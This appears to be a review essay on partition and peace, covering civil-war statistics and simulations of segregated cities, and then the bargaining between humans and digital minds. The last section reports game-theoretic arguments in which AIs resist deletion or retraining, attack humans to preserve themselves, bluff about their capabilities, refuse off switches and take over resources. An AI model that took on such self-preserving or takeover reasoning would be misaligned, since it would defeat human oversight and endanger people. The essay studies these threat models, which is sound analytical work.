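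By Chapman and Roeder's coding, peace lasted in six of the seven cases: all five secessions and one of the two partitions. Two partitions are too few to support a conclusion, but the favourable figure of 14% comes mostly from secessions, which did not require anyone to decide which villages went to which side.

Sambanis combined the two because policymakers usually want to know whether separation keeps the peace, however it came about, and because Kaufmann had himself used secessions as evidence. This is reasonable for a general question about independence, but less helpful for learning from the four familiar partitions, which barely appear in the data. Of the four, the strict list of 12 includes only Cyprus, in 1974. The lenient list adds India and the earlier division of Cyprus. The Palestine war of 1948 is on neither list, and Ireland's partition was too early for all of these studies.

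### Wars between the new states

A partition can turn a civil war into an international one. Two groups in separate states cannot fight another civil war against each other, so complete separation will appear to work almost by definition in a study that counts only civil wars. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl therefore counted wars between the successor states as failures, along with new wars involving other groups.

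A test that follows a partition for only two or five years misses many of the wars that come after it. Eritrea's war of independence from Ethiopia ended in 1991, and a war between the two countries that killed tens of thousands of people began in 1998. Sambanis's original data record the division of Azerbaijan in the 1990s as peaceful, because the war over Nagorno-Karabakh did not resume on a large scale until 2020.

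Chapman and Roeder used data on pairs of states from 1886 to 1992 to test directly whether two states that had once belonged to the same country were more likely to threaten or fight each other than similar pairs that had not. They found no significant difference. But when they looked only at the first 25 years after independence and defined a shared origin more narrowly, the estimate rose to roughly twice the odds of a dispute. If there were no real difference, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The data end before the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

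The model compares successor states with other neighbouring states. This comparison covers only part of the question, because an undivided country cannot fight an interstate war with itself.

South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, is too recent for any of these datasets and would be difficult to classify. Its people had voted almost unanimously to leave Sudan, and other states recognised it immediately. The two countries fought briefly over an oil field in 2012 but avoided a full-scale war. In December 2013 a civil war broke out inside South Sudan, and researchers later estimated that it led to nearly 400,000 deaths. The partition could count as a partial success if researchers measured only violence between the old enemies, but it would have to count as a disaster if they measured everyone's safety.

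### Partitions after the worst wars

By Chapman and Roeder's measure of war deaths, the wars that ended in recognised partition were typically about ten times as deadly as those that ended in a single state without autonomy. Sambanis found that peace was less likely to last after more destructive wars, so a comparison that ignores this difference could make partition look worse than it is.

Other differences between the cases bias the comparison in favour of partition. Peacekeepers were present after 71% of the partitions in Chapman and Roeder's data, but after only a third of the settlements that kept a single state without autonomy. A group that wins its own state may also have a strong army or a powerful ally, either of which could deter a new war. Researchers can adjust for peacekeepers because they have counted them, but they would find it much harder to measure an ally's determination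 or how badly each side still wants the other's land.

Adjusting for deaths is also a problem because partition can cause them. In India, much of the killing happened as people fled across the new border. The studies count those deaths toward the severity of the war, then count the partition as a success because India and Pakistan did not return to war within two years. Sambanis acknowledges that partition may have caused some of the violence that appears to have led to it. These studies can at best estimate whether killing resumes after a partition, and they leave out how many people die during the partition itself.

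Comparing countries one by one also misses the incentives that worry Fearon. If a partition in one country encouraged rebels in another to fight, and they lost, their war would enter the data as a conflict without partition. If fighting later resumed there, partition would look better by comparison.

### Countries that separated peacefully

The comparisons of civil wars leave out peaceful separations, such as those of Singapore in 1965 and Czechoslovakia in 1993. Sambanis reasoned that war cannot return to a country that has not had one, just as a trial of a treatment needs patients who are ill. The exclusion makes sense for studying whether war recurs, but someone considering separation before any violence, as Caviola does, would also want to know about the peaceful cases.

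Czechoslovakia split after the election of June 1992, when the winning parties in its two republics could not agree on economic policy or on how much power the federal government should have. Their leaders negotiated a separation within months. They never held a referendum, and polls suggested that most people in both republics would have voted against separating. The two sides divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with population, and formed a customs union. They had planned to share a currency for longer than the six weeks or so that it lasted.

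The border between the Czech and Slovak republics already existed, and few people were on the wrong side of it. Slovaks made up about 3% of the Czech population, and Czechs about 1% of Slovakia's. Both governments also hoped to join the European Union, so they had good reason to behave well. Slovakia still had a minority of more than half a million Hungarians next to Hungary, and relations were sometimes tense, but no war followed.

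Singapore had been part of Malaysia for less than two years when it left. Riots between Malays and Chinese in Singapore had killed 36 people in 1964, and the federal government feared that Singapore's ruling party would challenge Malay political dominance across the country. With Singapore included, Chinese Malaysians slightly outnumbered Malays. Leaders on both sides secretly agreed to separate, and the Malaysian parliament approved the separation with no opposing votes on 9 August 1965. The agreement guaranteed Singapore's contracts to buy water from Malaysia.

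Both countries remained ethnically mixed after the separation. Malays made up about a seventh of Singapore's population, and Chinese made up more than a third of peninsular Malaysia's. Riots in Kuala Lumpur in 1969 killed nearly 200 people by the official count, yet Malaysia and Singapore have never gone to war. Of these cases, this one is also the closest to Caviola's main reason for separating humans from digital minds, since one population feared that the other would outvote it.

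In both cases the border was already clear and the two governments agreed to separate. The two sides had not fought a civil war against each other, and nobody had to move. Singapore's case suggests that separation can be peaceful even when both sides keep large minorities, if neither government tries to rescue or expel them.

Yugoslavia shows what can happen when a government does not accept the border. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on the same day in June 1991. Slovenia had few Serbs, and its war lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people. In Croatia, about 12% of the population was Serb. Many of these Serbs rejected the new state, and the Yugoslav army supported them. Macedonia, which also had few Serbs, left Yugoslavia without a war in 1991, though part of its Albanian minority began an insurgency ten years later.

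Including the peaceful cases in the statistics would make separation look safer, partly because it would add cases like Czechoslovakia, where Czechs and Slovaks would probably not have fought each other if they had stayed together. Chapman and Roeder included such cases in a broader test of states created between 1955 and 2002. Among those at peace at independence, ethnic violence later broke out in 5 of the 25 created by partition (20%) and 15 of the 67 created in other ways, mostly by decolonisation (22%).

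### Autonomy and newer research

Chapman and Roeder's figures make autonomy look like the worst settlement. Cederman, Hug and colleagues challenged this pessimism in a 2015 article in the *American Political Science Review*. They argued that sceptics had often relied on selected cases, and that governments tend to offer autonomy to groups that are already likely to rebel. After trying to correct for this, they found that autonomy reduced the risk of conflict with groups that had not fought the government before. After a war, autonomy alone usually came too late and was not enough to prevent further conflict, but it worked better when the group also shared power in the central government.

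This fits some of what Chapman and Roeder found, since all of their cases came after wars. For the same reason, their 67% failure rate is weak evidence about offering autonomy to a group that is still at peace.

In *Redemption through Rebellion* (2022), Cederman, Seraina Rüegger and Guy Schvitz found that conflict was more likely when state borders split an ethnic group, especially if the group had once been more united. Nationalists can then promise to restore that unity. A partition that separates enemies may also split an ethnic group between two states, as the partition of India split the Bengalis and Punjabis, although those divisions have not led to major wars for reunification.

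*Segregation and the onset of civil war* compares countries and reports that civil war is more likely to begin where ethnic groups live more separately. People who live among their own group have less contact with others and can organise a rebellion more easily. A partitionist could answer that these groups still shared a state and so had something to rebel against. But the finding is still a problem for any plan that separates people first and leaves sovereignty until later.

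## Local studies and simulations of separated groups

Comparing places within one country avoids some problems of comparing whole countries, because neighbouring districts usually have the same government and are involved in the same war. Some researchers instead simulate cities and move the border to see what changes.

### Veterans and expulsions in 1947

Indian districts with a similar religious mix had very different experiences of partition. Jha and Wilkinson (2012), in *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, traced part of the difference to the Second World War. Some districts had sent many men to the British Indian Army. Recruits had little say in where their battalions served, and some battalions fought at the front for long periods while others saw little action. Districts that had supplied similar soldiers therefore got back veterans with different amounts of combat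 experience, and these differences had little to do with politics at home.

In mixed districts whose veterans had seen more combat, more of the religious minority had disappeared by the next census and more migrants of the majority's religion had arrived, but fewer people seem to have died. Jha and Wilkinson concluded that combat had taught men to organise, because if the war had only made them more brutal, more killing should have accompanied the expulsions. Veterans may also have had better access to weapons, and the effect of weapons is hard to separate from that of organisational skill.

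The result supports Posen's view that a group's cohesion is a military asset. It fits less well with Kaufmann's view that there is danger wherever hostile groups live intermingled. A mixed district was apparently much more likely to lose its minority if it also had men who knew how to organize an expulsion, so disbanding armed groups might have protected people without moving them. *The Aftermath of War* extends the argument from India to French soldiers who had fought in the American War of Independence and to the political violence of the French Revolution.

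### Borders that cut through a group

European governments drew most of Africa's borders in the late nineteenth century, when they knew little about the land. About 80% of these borders follow lines of latitude or longitude. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, joked that the powers were giving each other mountains and rivers they couldn't locate. The borders split some ethnic homelands between two or more colonies and left others whole.

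In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (2011, later revised), Michalopoulos and Papaioannou treated the colonial borders that split ethnic homelands as a natural experiment. They compared split and unsplit homelands within the same country, using records of political violence from 1997 to 2013. Split homelands tended to be larger and were more likely to contain lakes, but the two groups were otherwise similar in geography, precolonial economy and earlier conflict.

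Conflict was about 40% more intense in the split homelands. The excess came mainly from fighting between governments and rebels, and from military interventions by neighbouring countries. Riots, protests and clashes between non-state groups were no more common there. This pattern fits an old argument by historians of Africa that governments use a divided people to destabilise the country next door and distrust the members who live on their own side of the border. National governments were also about 9 percentage points more likely to discriminate against split groups. In surveys of more than 85,000 households, members of those groups owned less and had less education than other people in the same country.

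The borders did little of this damage at first. Africans could usually walk across them, so most chiefs had no strong reason to object. The borders mattered much more at independence, when each side got its own government and army.

Ito (2020), in *Why Does Ethnic Partition Foster Violence?*, studied only groups with no share of power in their central government, 89 of them split and 150 whole. Being split raised the chance that a conflict would start in a given year by about 0.8 percentage points. Over twenty years, that would mean about 16 extra conflicts for every 100 groups. The estimate barely changed when Ito tried all 1,024 combinations of ten control variables. Ito calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result only if it roughly doubled both the odds of being split and the odds of conflict.

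Ito found that colonial borders were more likely to split homelands with more farmland, so the borders weren't wholly accidental. Ito also found no clear link between being split and being shut out of government. The best estimate was an increase of about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 10. This makes the political part of Michalopoulos and Papaioannou's explanation less certain, but doesn't refute it, because exclusion is a broader category than discrimination.

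The African studies measure the harm from drawing a border through a group. They offer almost no evidence about separating groups that are killing each other, which is what Kaufmann proposes, so they don't prove that partition causes war. A single border can both divide a group and separate enemies, as Radcliffe's did in Punjab.

### Boundaries between groups

Switzerland has four national languages and a history of religious war, yet it is peaceful. In *Good Fences*, Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues (2014) attributed much of this peace to the country's mountains and lakes and to the borders of its self-governing cantons.

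Their model takes a census map and searches for patches where one group forms an island or peninsula surrounded by another. It does not simulate people. The idea is that violence arises around patches a few dozen kilometres across, because residents of much smaller patches cannot impose their customs on public places and residents of much larger ones rarely meet outsiders. The model gives every location a score for its propensity to violence, and the researchers expect violence where the score exceeds about 0.3. They represent a boundary by treating everyone beyond it as neutral.

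Without boundaries, the highest score between Swiss language groups was 0.48. Adding the mountains and lakes lowered it to 0.33. For Catholics and Protestants, the highest score was 0.57 without boundaries, 0.42 with the cantons, and 0.20 with the smaller self-governing districts of one canton, Graubünden. The highest remaining score for language was in the north-west of the canton of Bern, next to the Jura mountains, which have gaps. French-speaking separatists there carried out arson attacks and bombings, and in 1979 Switzerland gave part of the area a canton of its own.

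One violent area in a rich, stable democracy is a weak test, so the former Yugoslavia matters more. In a 2011 version of the study, Rutherford and colleagues compared maps of distance from predicted violence and distance from reported violence. The correlation was 0.72 when the model left out political borders and 0.85 when it included them. The improvement came from the edges of Slovenia and Macedonia, where the model without borders had predicted violence that did not happen. Inside Croatia and Bosnia, adding borders made almost no difference, because the borders there did not follow the lines between groups.

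These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Neighbouring points on a map have similar distances, so thousands of them add little independent evidence. Slovenia also had few Serbs to rescue, which would explain its short war even if its border had no special effect. The Swiss drew some of their internal boundaries to settle religious quarrels, so a willingness to compromise may have produced both the boundaries and the peace.

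If the model is right, though, it is a problem for both sides of the partition debate, because thorough mixing is as safe as thorough separation, and a plan that moves people from mixing towards separation could pass through the dangerous patch sizes on the way. The Swiss boundaries also worked without sovereignty, which Chapman and Roeder think a lasting separation needs. In *Shared Space*, Cunningham and Weidmann argue that internal boundaries matter for a more political reason, which is that conflict is more likely where several ethnic groups have to compete for resources and power within one local administrative unit.

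### Baghdad and the timing of policing

In 2007 the United States sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq, and sectarian killing in Baghdad fell sharply. Supporters of this "surge" credited the troops. Sceptics answered that Sunnis and Shias had by then fled or been driven out of so many mixed neighbourhoods that the killers had few targets left.

Weidmann and Salehyan (2013), in *Violence and Ethnic Segregation*, built an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many people, called agents, who each follow a few rules. Most of the agents are peaceful civilians who move away from violence, but some are insurgents who attack members of the other group. The researchers started from real data on where Sunnis and Shias lived and compared the simulated attacks with the recorded ones.

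These simple rules reproduced the main patterns of violence and segregation in the city. That makes the sceptics' account plausible, but Weidmann and Salehyan acknowledge that the simulation can't establish how much the surge contributed. When they added police who sometimes catch insurgents, even a little policing greatly reduced the violence if it began early, but the effect shrank quickly the later policing began.

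The result on timing complicates the claim that partition is a last resort. By the time outsiders take separation seriously, a modest police force that might have been enough a year earlier may no longer be. But a simulation in which police only remove insurgents is bound to make policing look good. Real police can belong to one side, as Belfast's Special Constabulary did, and the police in Baghdad included members of Shia militias.

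### Four futures for Jerusalem

*Group Segregation and Urban Violence* (Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues, 2013) adapts the Baghdad approach by letting the relationship between groups vary. Its agents represent Palestinians, ultra-Orthodox Jews and other Jews, distributed across Jerusalem's 77 neighbourhoods as in the real city. Each agent meets someone nearby, or a member of the Israeli security forces, and the encounter may turn violent. Agents then decide whether to move to a calmer neighbourhood where enough of their own group live.

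The chance that an encounter turns violent is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(τ − θ)/λ))

Here τ is the social distance between the two groups, a measure of tension from 0 to 1, and θ is the agent's threshold for violence. The constant λ sets how sharply the chance rises as tension passes the threshold, and a value of 0.05 fitted the data best. The threshold is

θ = ((1 − v) + (1 − d) + s) ÷ 3

where v is the memory of recent violence nearby, d is the discrimination the agent's group perceives and s is the level of policing. All three run from 0 to 1. Memories fade in quiet periods, while policing jumps to its maximum after an attack and then declines.

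In an invented case where v, d and s are all 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5. A social distance of 0.4 gives a 12% chance of violence, and a distance of 0.6 gives 88%. In the fitted model, about one in a thousand encounters across the whole city turned violent, compared with one in ten between Palestinians and Israeli security forces.

To fit the model, the researchers tried many values for social distance and discrimination and kept those that best matched the violence recorded from 2001 to 2009. The model correctly classified 59 of the 77 neighbourhoods as violent or peaceful for 2001–2004, and 64 for 2005–2009. The first result is only slightly better than calling every neighbourhood violent, which would have been right for 53. The second is far better than calling every neighbourhood peaceful, which would have been right for 40. The correlation between simulated and actual numbers of attacks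 rose from 0.33 in the first period to 0.65 in the second. The fit may have been weaker in the first period because it included the second Palestinian uprising, when many attackers travelled across the city, whereas in the model people fight only near home.

Bhavnani and colleagues then ran four possible futures a hundred times each and compared them with 2005–2009.

| Future | What changes | Violent events | Neighbourhoods with violence |
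|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Israel keeps the whole city and Jewish settlement in the east continues | +6% | +3% |
| Bill Clinton's proposal of 2000 | Each state takes the areas where its people predominate | −33% | −10% |
| Palestinian proposal | Stricter division, with some newer Jewish areas dismantled | −42% | −19% |
| Return to the 1967 line | All Jewish neighbourhoods in the east dismantled | −52% | −32% |

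Violence fell as separation increased, and much of the remaining violence moved to the new dividing line. This is some of the most direct support for partition in any local study, but part of the reduction may have little to do with keeping civilians apart. All three divisions also replace Israeli police with Palestinian police in much of East Jerusalem. Clashes between Palestinians and Israeli forces were the largest category of violence in 2005–2009, so removing those forces would have prevented many attacks even if civilians had kept to their usual routines.

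The model also starts with the new arrangement already in place. Returning to the 1967 line would mean removing a very large number of Jewish residents, and the model cannot estimate how many people would die resisting removal.

The researchers next changed how the groups felt about each other. If a division like Clinton's made relations worse, its benefit disappeared. If relations improved, business as usual reduced violence about as much as a return to the 1967 line had. This is partly because the model's curve is steep, so a small change in tension near the threshold makes a large difference. Still, *Group Segregation and Urban Violence*, a later note from Geneva's Graduate Institute, says that readers overlooked this finding and concentrated on the borders.

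*Geographies of violence in Jerusalem* (Rokem, Weiss and Miodownik, 2018) maps attacks against the city's streets and argues that urban violence is largely a matter of mobility. This is consistent with the first model's poor results for 2001–2004, since where people live doesn't reliably predict where they will fight if they can travel.

### Fewer encounters, worse relations

Research on other cities seems mixed on whether segregation reduces violence. Bhavnani and colleagues cite evidence that the 2002 violence in Ahmedabad, in Gujarat, was worse in mixed neighbourhoods than in segregated ones. They also cite work attributing the 2001 riots in Bradford and other English towns to segregation.

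Separation can reduce violence or increase it, because the number of attacks depends on both how often people meet and how likely each meeting is to turn violent. Suppose two groups have 10,000 encounters a day and one in a thousand turns violent, which makes ten attacks. A wall reduces the encounters to 4,000. If the risk per encounter stays the same, there will be four attacks a day. If the wall triples that risk, there will be twelve. In this example, separation reduces attacks as long as it multiplies the risk per encounter by less than 2.5.

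A laboratory experiment suggests that separation raises the risk, or at least the hostility behind it. People who live apart may have disliked each other to begin with, so in *The Effect of Segregation on Intergroup Relations*, Enos and Celaya (2018) randomly assigned people to segregated or mixed seating. Segregation changed how participants perceived the others and made them favour their own group in decisions that had a cost. In *Sharing Spaces*, a review of research on segregation, Weiss (2020) treats this as a psychological effect separate from any loss of contact. Merely seeing people sorted into two blocks seems to make the difference between them more noticeable.

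The participants spent a short time in a safe room, and showing bias in a small decision is very different from killing a neighbour. The experiment therefore can't show how much a real border would raise the risk in an encounter, or whether the increase would be close to 2.5 times. It also doesn't show that mixing people would reverse the effect. Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2023) ran a randomised experiment on contact between ethnic groups with 2,395 students in Hungary. They point out that most of the field experiments supporting contact took place in unusual settings.

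Separation also affects planned violence. In Belfast, Catholics and Protestants fled to separate areas when the Troubles began. *Diversity and violence during conflict migration*, a study of Northern Ireland, describes these enclaves as both refuges and safe places from which to organise attacks. It cites Niall Cunningham and Ian Gregory, who found that homogeneous areas were the deadliest, and later work that found violence both in these areas and along their boundaries.

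*Modeling civil violence in Afghanistan* (2012) also produced mixed results. In the simulation, armed groups were more likely to attack civilians where rival ethnic groups lived near each other, as Kaufmann would expect, but minorities concentrated in one area also faced a higher risk. Moving a vulnerable group into a single district might therefore put it in more danger unless the new boundary came with a force able to defend the group.

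A border can change relations between groups through its effects on ordinary government. In Bosnia, the line agreed at Dayton in 1995 cut some municipalities in two. *Together or Separate?* (2012), Georgia Tech's summary of a seminar paper, compares these with municipalities that stayed whole, using data from 1986 to 2006. The divided municipalities provided 58% more primary schools per person and 37% more teachers, possibly because residents of the same ethnicity found it easier to agree on what their children should learn. But only the local majority benefited, so minority families who remained had a new reason to resent the line.

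## Bargaining between humans and digital minds

In the Jerusalem simulations, better relations between the groups reduced violence about as much as a new border did. Several writers on AI hope that trade and shared laws can similarly keep the peace between humans and digital minds. Nobody has observed a society that contains both, so these writers rely on game theory, economics and analogies with human history. Most of them discuss AI systems that pursue their own goals, whether or not the systems are conscious, and this would include self-determining digital minds.

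### Why each side might attack

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, present the most developed alternative to separation in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start from present law, under which a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. They imagine an AI roughly as capable as humans that shares only some of the company's goals. The company would gain by replacing it with one that shares more of them. The AI cannot pursue its own goals once deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would support the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable humans in general. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that earlier writers had neglected the danger that an AI might attack humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

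Salib and Goldstein use invented payoffs to model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting AIs down, retraining them and taking total control of them.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 from peace.

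Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a lot and that striking first is a large advantage. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would want to attack a peaceful opponent, though either might still attack out of fear. They acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

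Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans under this right still force the AIs to work, but treat them well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to them, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans get 3,500. The right keeps the peace only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than the 3,000 they would have from leaving the AIs alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work.

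Humans also give something up by granting the right, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it later. And the peace depends on exploitation, because the AIs would do better by attacking if humans became kinder and left them alone.

### Peace through trade

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, since a successful attacker would leave no court to punish the breach. A court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, by ordering either side to pay. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own what they earn and sue people who damage them, all of which corporations already have.

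Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack is worth at most 5,000 but ends trade for good. Since 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, humans and AIs who expect to make at least that many deals would each do better by keeping the other around.

Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that trade ends or that people value later gains less. They say that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. With their numbers, this is too optimistic. If there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trade ends for good, each side can expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking is better. Trade is better only if that chance is below 0.06%. More valuable deals would make peace more stable, but it would still depend on both sides expecting a long and fairly secure future together.

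Cooperation also depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If it is worth 14,000, a 10% chance that the other side will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would itself show them that humans intend to cooperate.

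This proposal is the main rival to separation because it relies on contact. A border is meant to prevent dangerous encounters, whereas Salib and Goldstein want billions of commercial ones, so that humans and AIs would each lose a great deal by destroying the other. The two ideas are partly compatible, because Caviola's border would be open to trade and Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts without a vote.

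Their human evidence includes two studies that Saumitra Jha wrote or co-wrote, and his work on Indian veterans also bears on partition. One study found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In the other, an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Both findings are encouraging, but they concern people with similar abilities who could not copy themselves. Trade does not guarantee peace among humans either, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

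### What humans would have to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, humans could still have something to offer even if AIs became better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, losing $500 of work. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant despite being twice as fast.

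An AI might likewise pay humans to maintain its computers so that it can use its own chips for something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of chips, since humans do not need them to live. But humans do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might prefer to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

They also accept that AIs could use their earnings to buy weapons, political influence or the means to become more capable. They would therefore deny AIs any general right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would require them to report how they use computing power. Courts could fine AIs that broke these rules, because the AIs would own property. Such rules would be much harder to impose on a jurisdiction governed by digital minds. But minds that want freedom might see the limits on copying and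 privacy as a reason to rebel.

Rights would make little difference to AIs that humans can easily control, or to AIs so powerful that they can win a war with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein think there is a wide range between these extremes. But if AI passes through that range quickly, peace between humans and AIs may not last long.

### Why bargaining might fail

Goldstein is more pessimistic in his own paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He begins with the standard observation that war destroys things both sides want. If two equally strong sides dispute something worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 of that value, each can expect 40 from fighting. Both would therefore do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40. Goldstein asks what might stop them from agreeing on one.

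Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both sides that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI because its abilities are hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to compare with. Researchers only partly understand how AI systems work internally, and the systems may behave differently outside the tests. Humans may also refuse to believe that a machine could be a serious opponent. Each side has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side cannot check. Goldstein recommends better measurement, war games, and AIs that reason about evidence in ways humans recognise.

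A commitment problem could prevent a deal even if both sides agreed about the present balance of power, because AIs might soon be strong enough to demand a new deal. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to grow stronger. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly as the systems grow, and AIs can help to build better AIs. Sudden jumps make a deal harder than steady growth does, since the two sides can sometimes adjust a bargain gradually.

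Some bargains would change the balance of power between humans and AIs. Humans might ask for an off switch, but AIs that agreed to one would give up much of their ability to resist later demands. AIs might ask for permission to improve themselves, and even limited permission would make them stronger. Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. This could help, but AIs strong enough to bargain may also be strong enough to reject these limits.

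### Borders as focal points

Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to contain. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often limit a war without talking, by stopping at a line that both can recognise. Schelling called such a line a focal point. It could be a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose, so that each spares the other's cities in the hope of protecting its own.

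AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs. Their data centres might be in human cities, where an attack would kill many people. Distance would also protect both sides less than it protects countries on different continents. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's old idea of a published price list for military actions, which could match each human city with a particular group of computers. He also suggests keeping civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones.

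His most relevant suggestion is to give AIs a physical state, for instance in Antarctica. The two sides could then fight over its borders without having to destroy each other. This is a more modest case for a border than Kaufmann's or Caviola's, since the border only has to give the two sides a place to stop fighting. It need not prevent war or keep the populations apart. But it would work only if most of the AIs' computers were in that state. An AI with copies all over the world would lose little if it lost Antarctica, so humans would gain little by respecting the border.

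Goldstein thinks AIs could fight humans without having their own state. AIs inside human countries could rebel, and he compares their position to that of an ethnic group living under a more powerful one. Politicians might also start a conflict by blaming AIs for lost jobs. He therefore considers political inclusion as well. Democracies have rarely fought each other, so AIs could become citizens of existing democracies or have their own democratic state. Citizenship might also lead AIs to identify with different countries, which would make it harder for them to unite against humans.

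The evidence that democracies keep peace with one another comes entirely from human democracies, where nobody could double the electorate in a month. Including digital minds in a human democracy would require solving the problem of rapid electorate growth, which led Caviola to propose separate jurisdictions. Goldstein offers no voting rule that solves it. A separate democratic AI state would avoid the problem, but its voters might still decide they wanted Earth for themselves.

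### Growth, speed and treaties

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) consider what would happen after such a division. They present their claims as tentative and do not fully endorse them. They suggest that a society with access to space could quickly become far larger than one without it, because almost all the resources of the solar system lie beyond Earth. The society with access would have little reason to start an expensive war early on, since it could wait until it was overwhelmingly stronger and then get what it wanted by threats.

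In a hypothetical example, an economy on Earth and one in space start at the same size. The Earth economy grows by 3% a year, while the space economy doubles every year. After ten years, the space economy is about 760 times as large. Both sides could defend their border at first, but by then only the space side could.

This is a serious problem for Caviola's concrete version, in which humans keep Earth and digital minds get everything else. In Goldstein's terms, this bargain changes the balance of power. Humans could keep some territory in space, or their own AIs could help defend Earth, but either would mean joining the same race to grow. Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements in place before such a race begins, to supplement the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space.

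They also worry about how fast digital societies would run. Suppose a human society has a war, revolution or mass confiscation of property once a century, and a digital society has them just as often by its own clock but runs 1,000 times faster. In human time, the digital society would have one about every five weeks. A person who lived for 80 years would have to survive 800 of them. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each one, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 3,000.

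The numbers are again invented, and the assumption behind them may be wrong, because building factories and moving armies takes time however fast the planners think. Many upheavals among digital minds might not affect humans at all, and a border could help contain them. Still, a settlement that would be very stable by human standards might not last nearly long enough. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need institutions far more stable than any in history.

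Two parties that distrust each other could jointly build an AI to enforce their agreement. Bostrom and Shulman call such an AI a treaty bot. It could apply terms too complicated for an ordinary contract, and exact copies of it would not gradually change their loyalties as human officials might. It would also be a neutral enforcer, which India and Pakistan lacked in 1947.

But a less capable party might not notice a flaw that the other had hidden in the treaty bot. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. Humans would then not have to detect hidden flaws, but they would have to build a capable enough bot themselves. For many purposes, it would need to be at least as intelligent as a human. Humans might manage this if they began early, but once digital minds were far ahead, any bot that humans could build might be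 too weak to restrain them.

Bostrom and Shulman also give a reason why war might destroy less than Salib and Goldstein expect. Killing a human population destroys most of what its economy can produce, but an attacker who hacks a digital population can delete or replace the minds and keep the computers running. This would make attacks on digital minds more profitable, including attacks by other digital minds, and humans might not be able to stay out of the resulting wars.

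### Would digital minds leave Earth alone?

Caviola himself worries that digital minds, which could live well on far less than humans need, might come to resent a planet reserved for humans. But he also gives reasons they might show restraint. If supporting humanity took less than 0.00001% of their resources, digital minds might not think it worth arguing about, though a strict welfare maximiser would still want that share. They might feel an obligation to humans as their ancestors, or value them as people value a rare species. They might also respect an arrangement they could overturn, as people in some countries keep a monarchy they could abolish. Caviola thinks the outcome would depend on how much more efficient digital minds were, how much they cared about these other values, and how strictly they tried to maximise welfare.

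Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about a compromise. They imagine giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into welfare, and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted only the greatest total welfare would get 99.99% of the best possible result. Humans might get more than 90% of what they could hope for, because there would be so many resources to divide. This is a good reason to agree on the division before anyone knows who will have the power, but it does not explain why the stronger side would keep the agreement afterwards.

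Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that abundance would not save humans. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to the claim that a superintelligence could easily do without the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, a similar fraction, which Arnault could easily spare but would not give to someone just because they asked. He argues that an AI that always had a use for more energy would surround the Sun with solar collectors, and Earth would go dark unless the AI chose to leave a gap.

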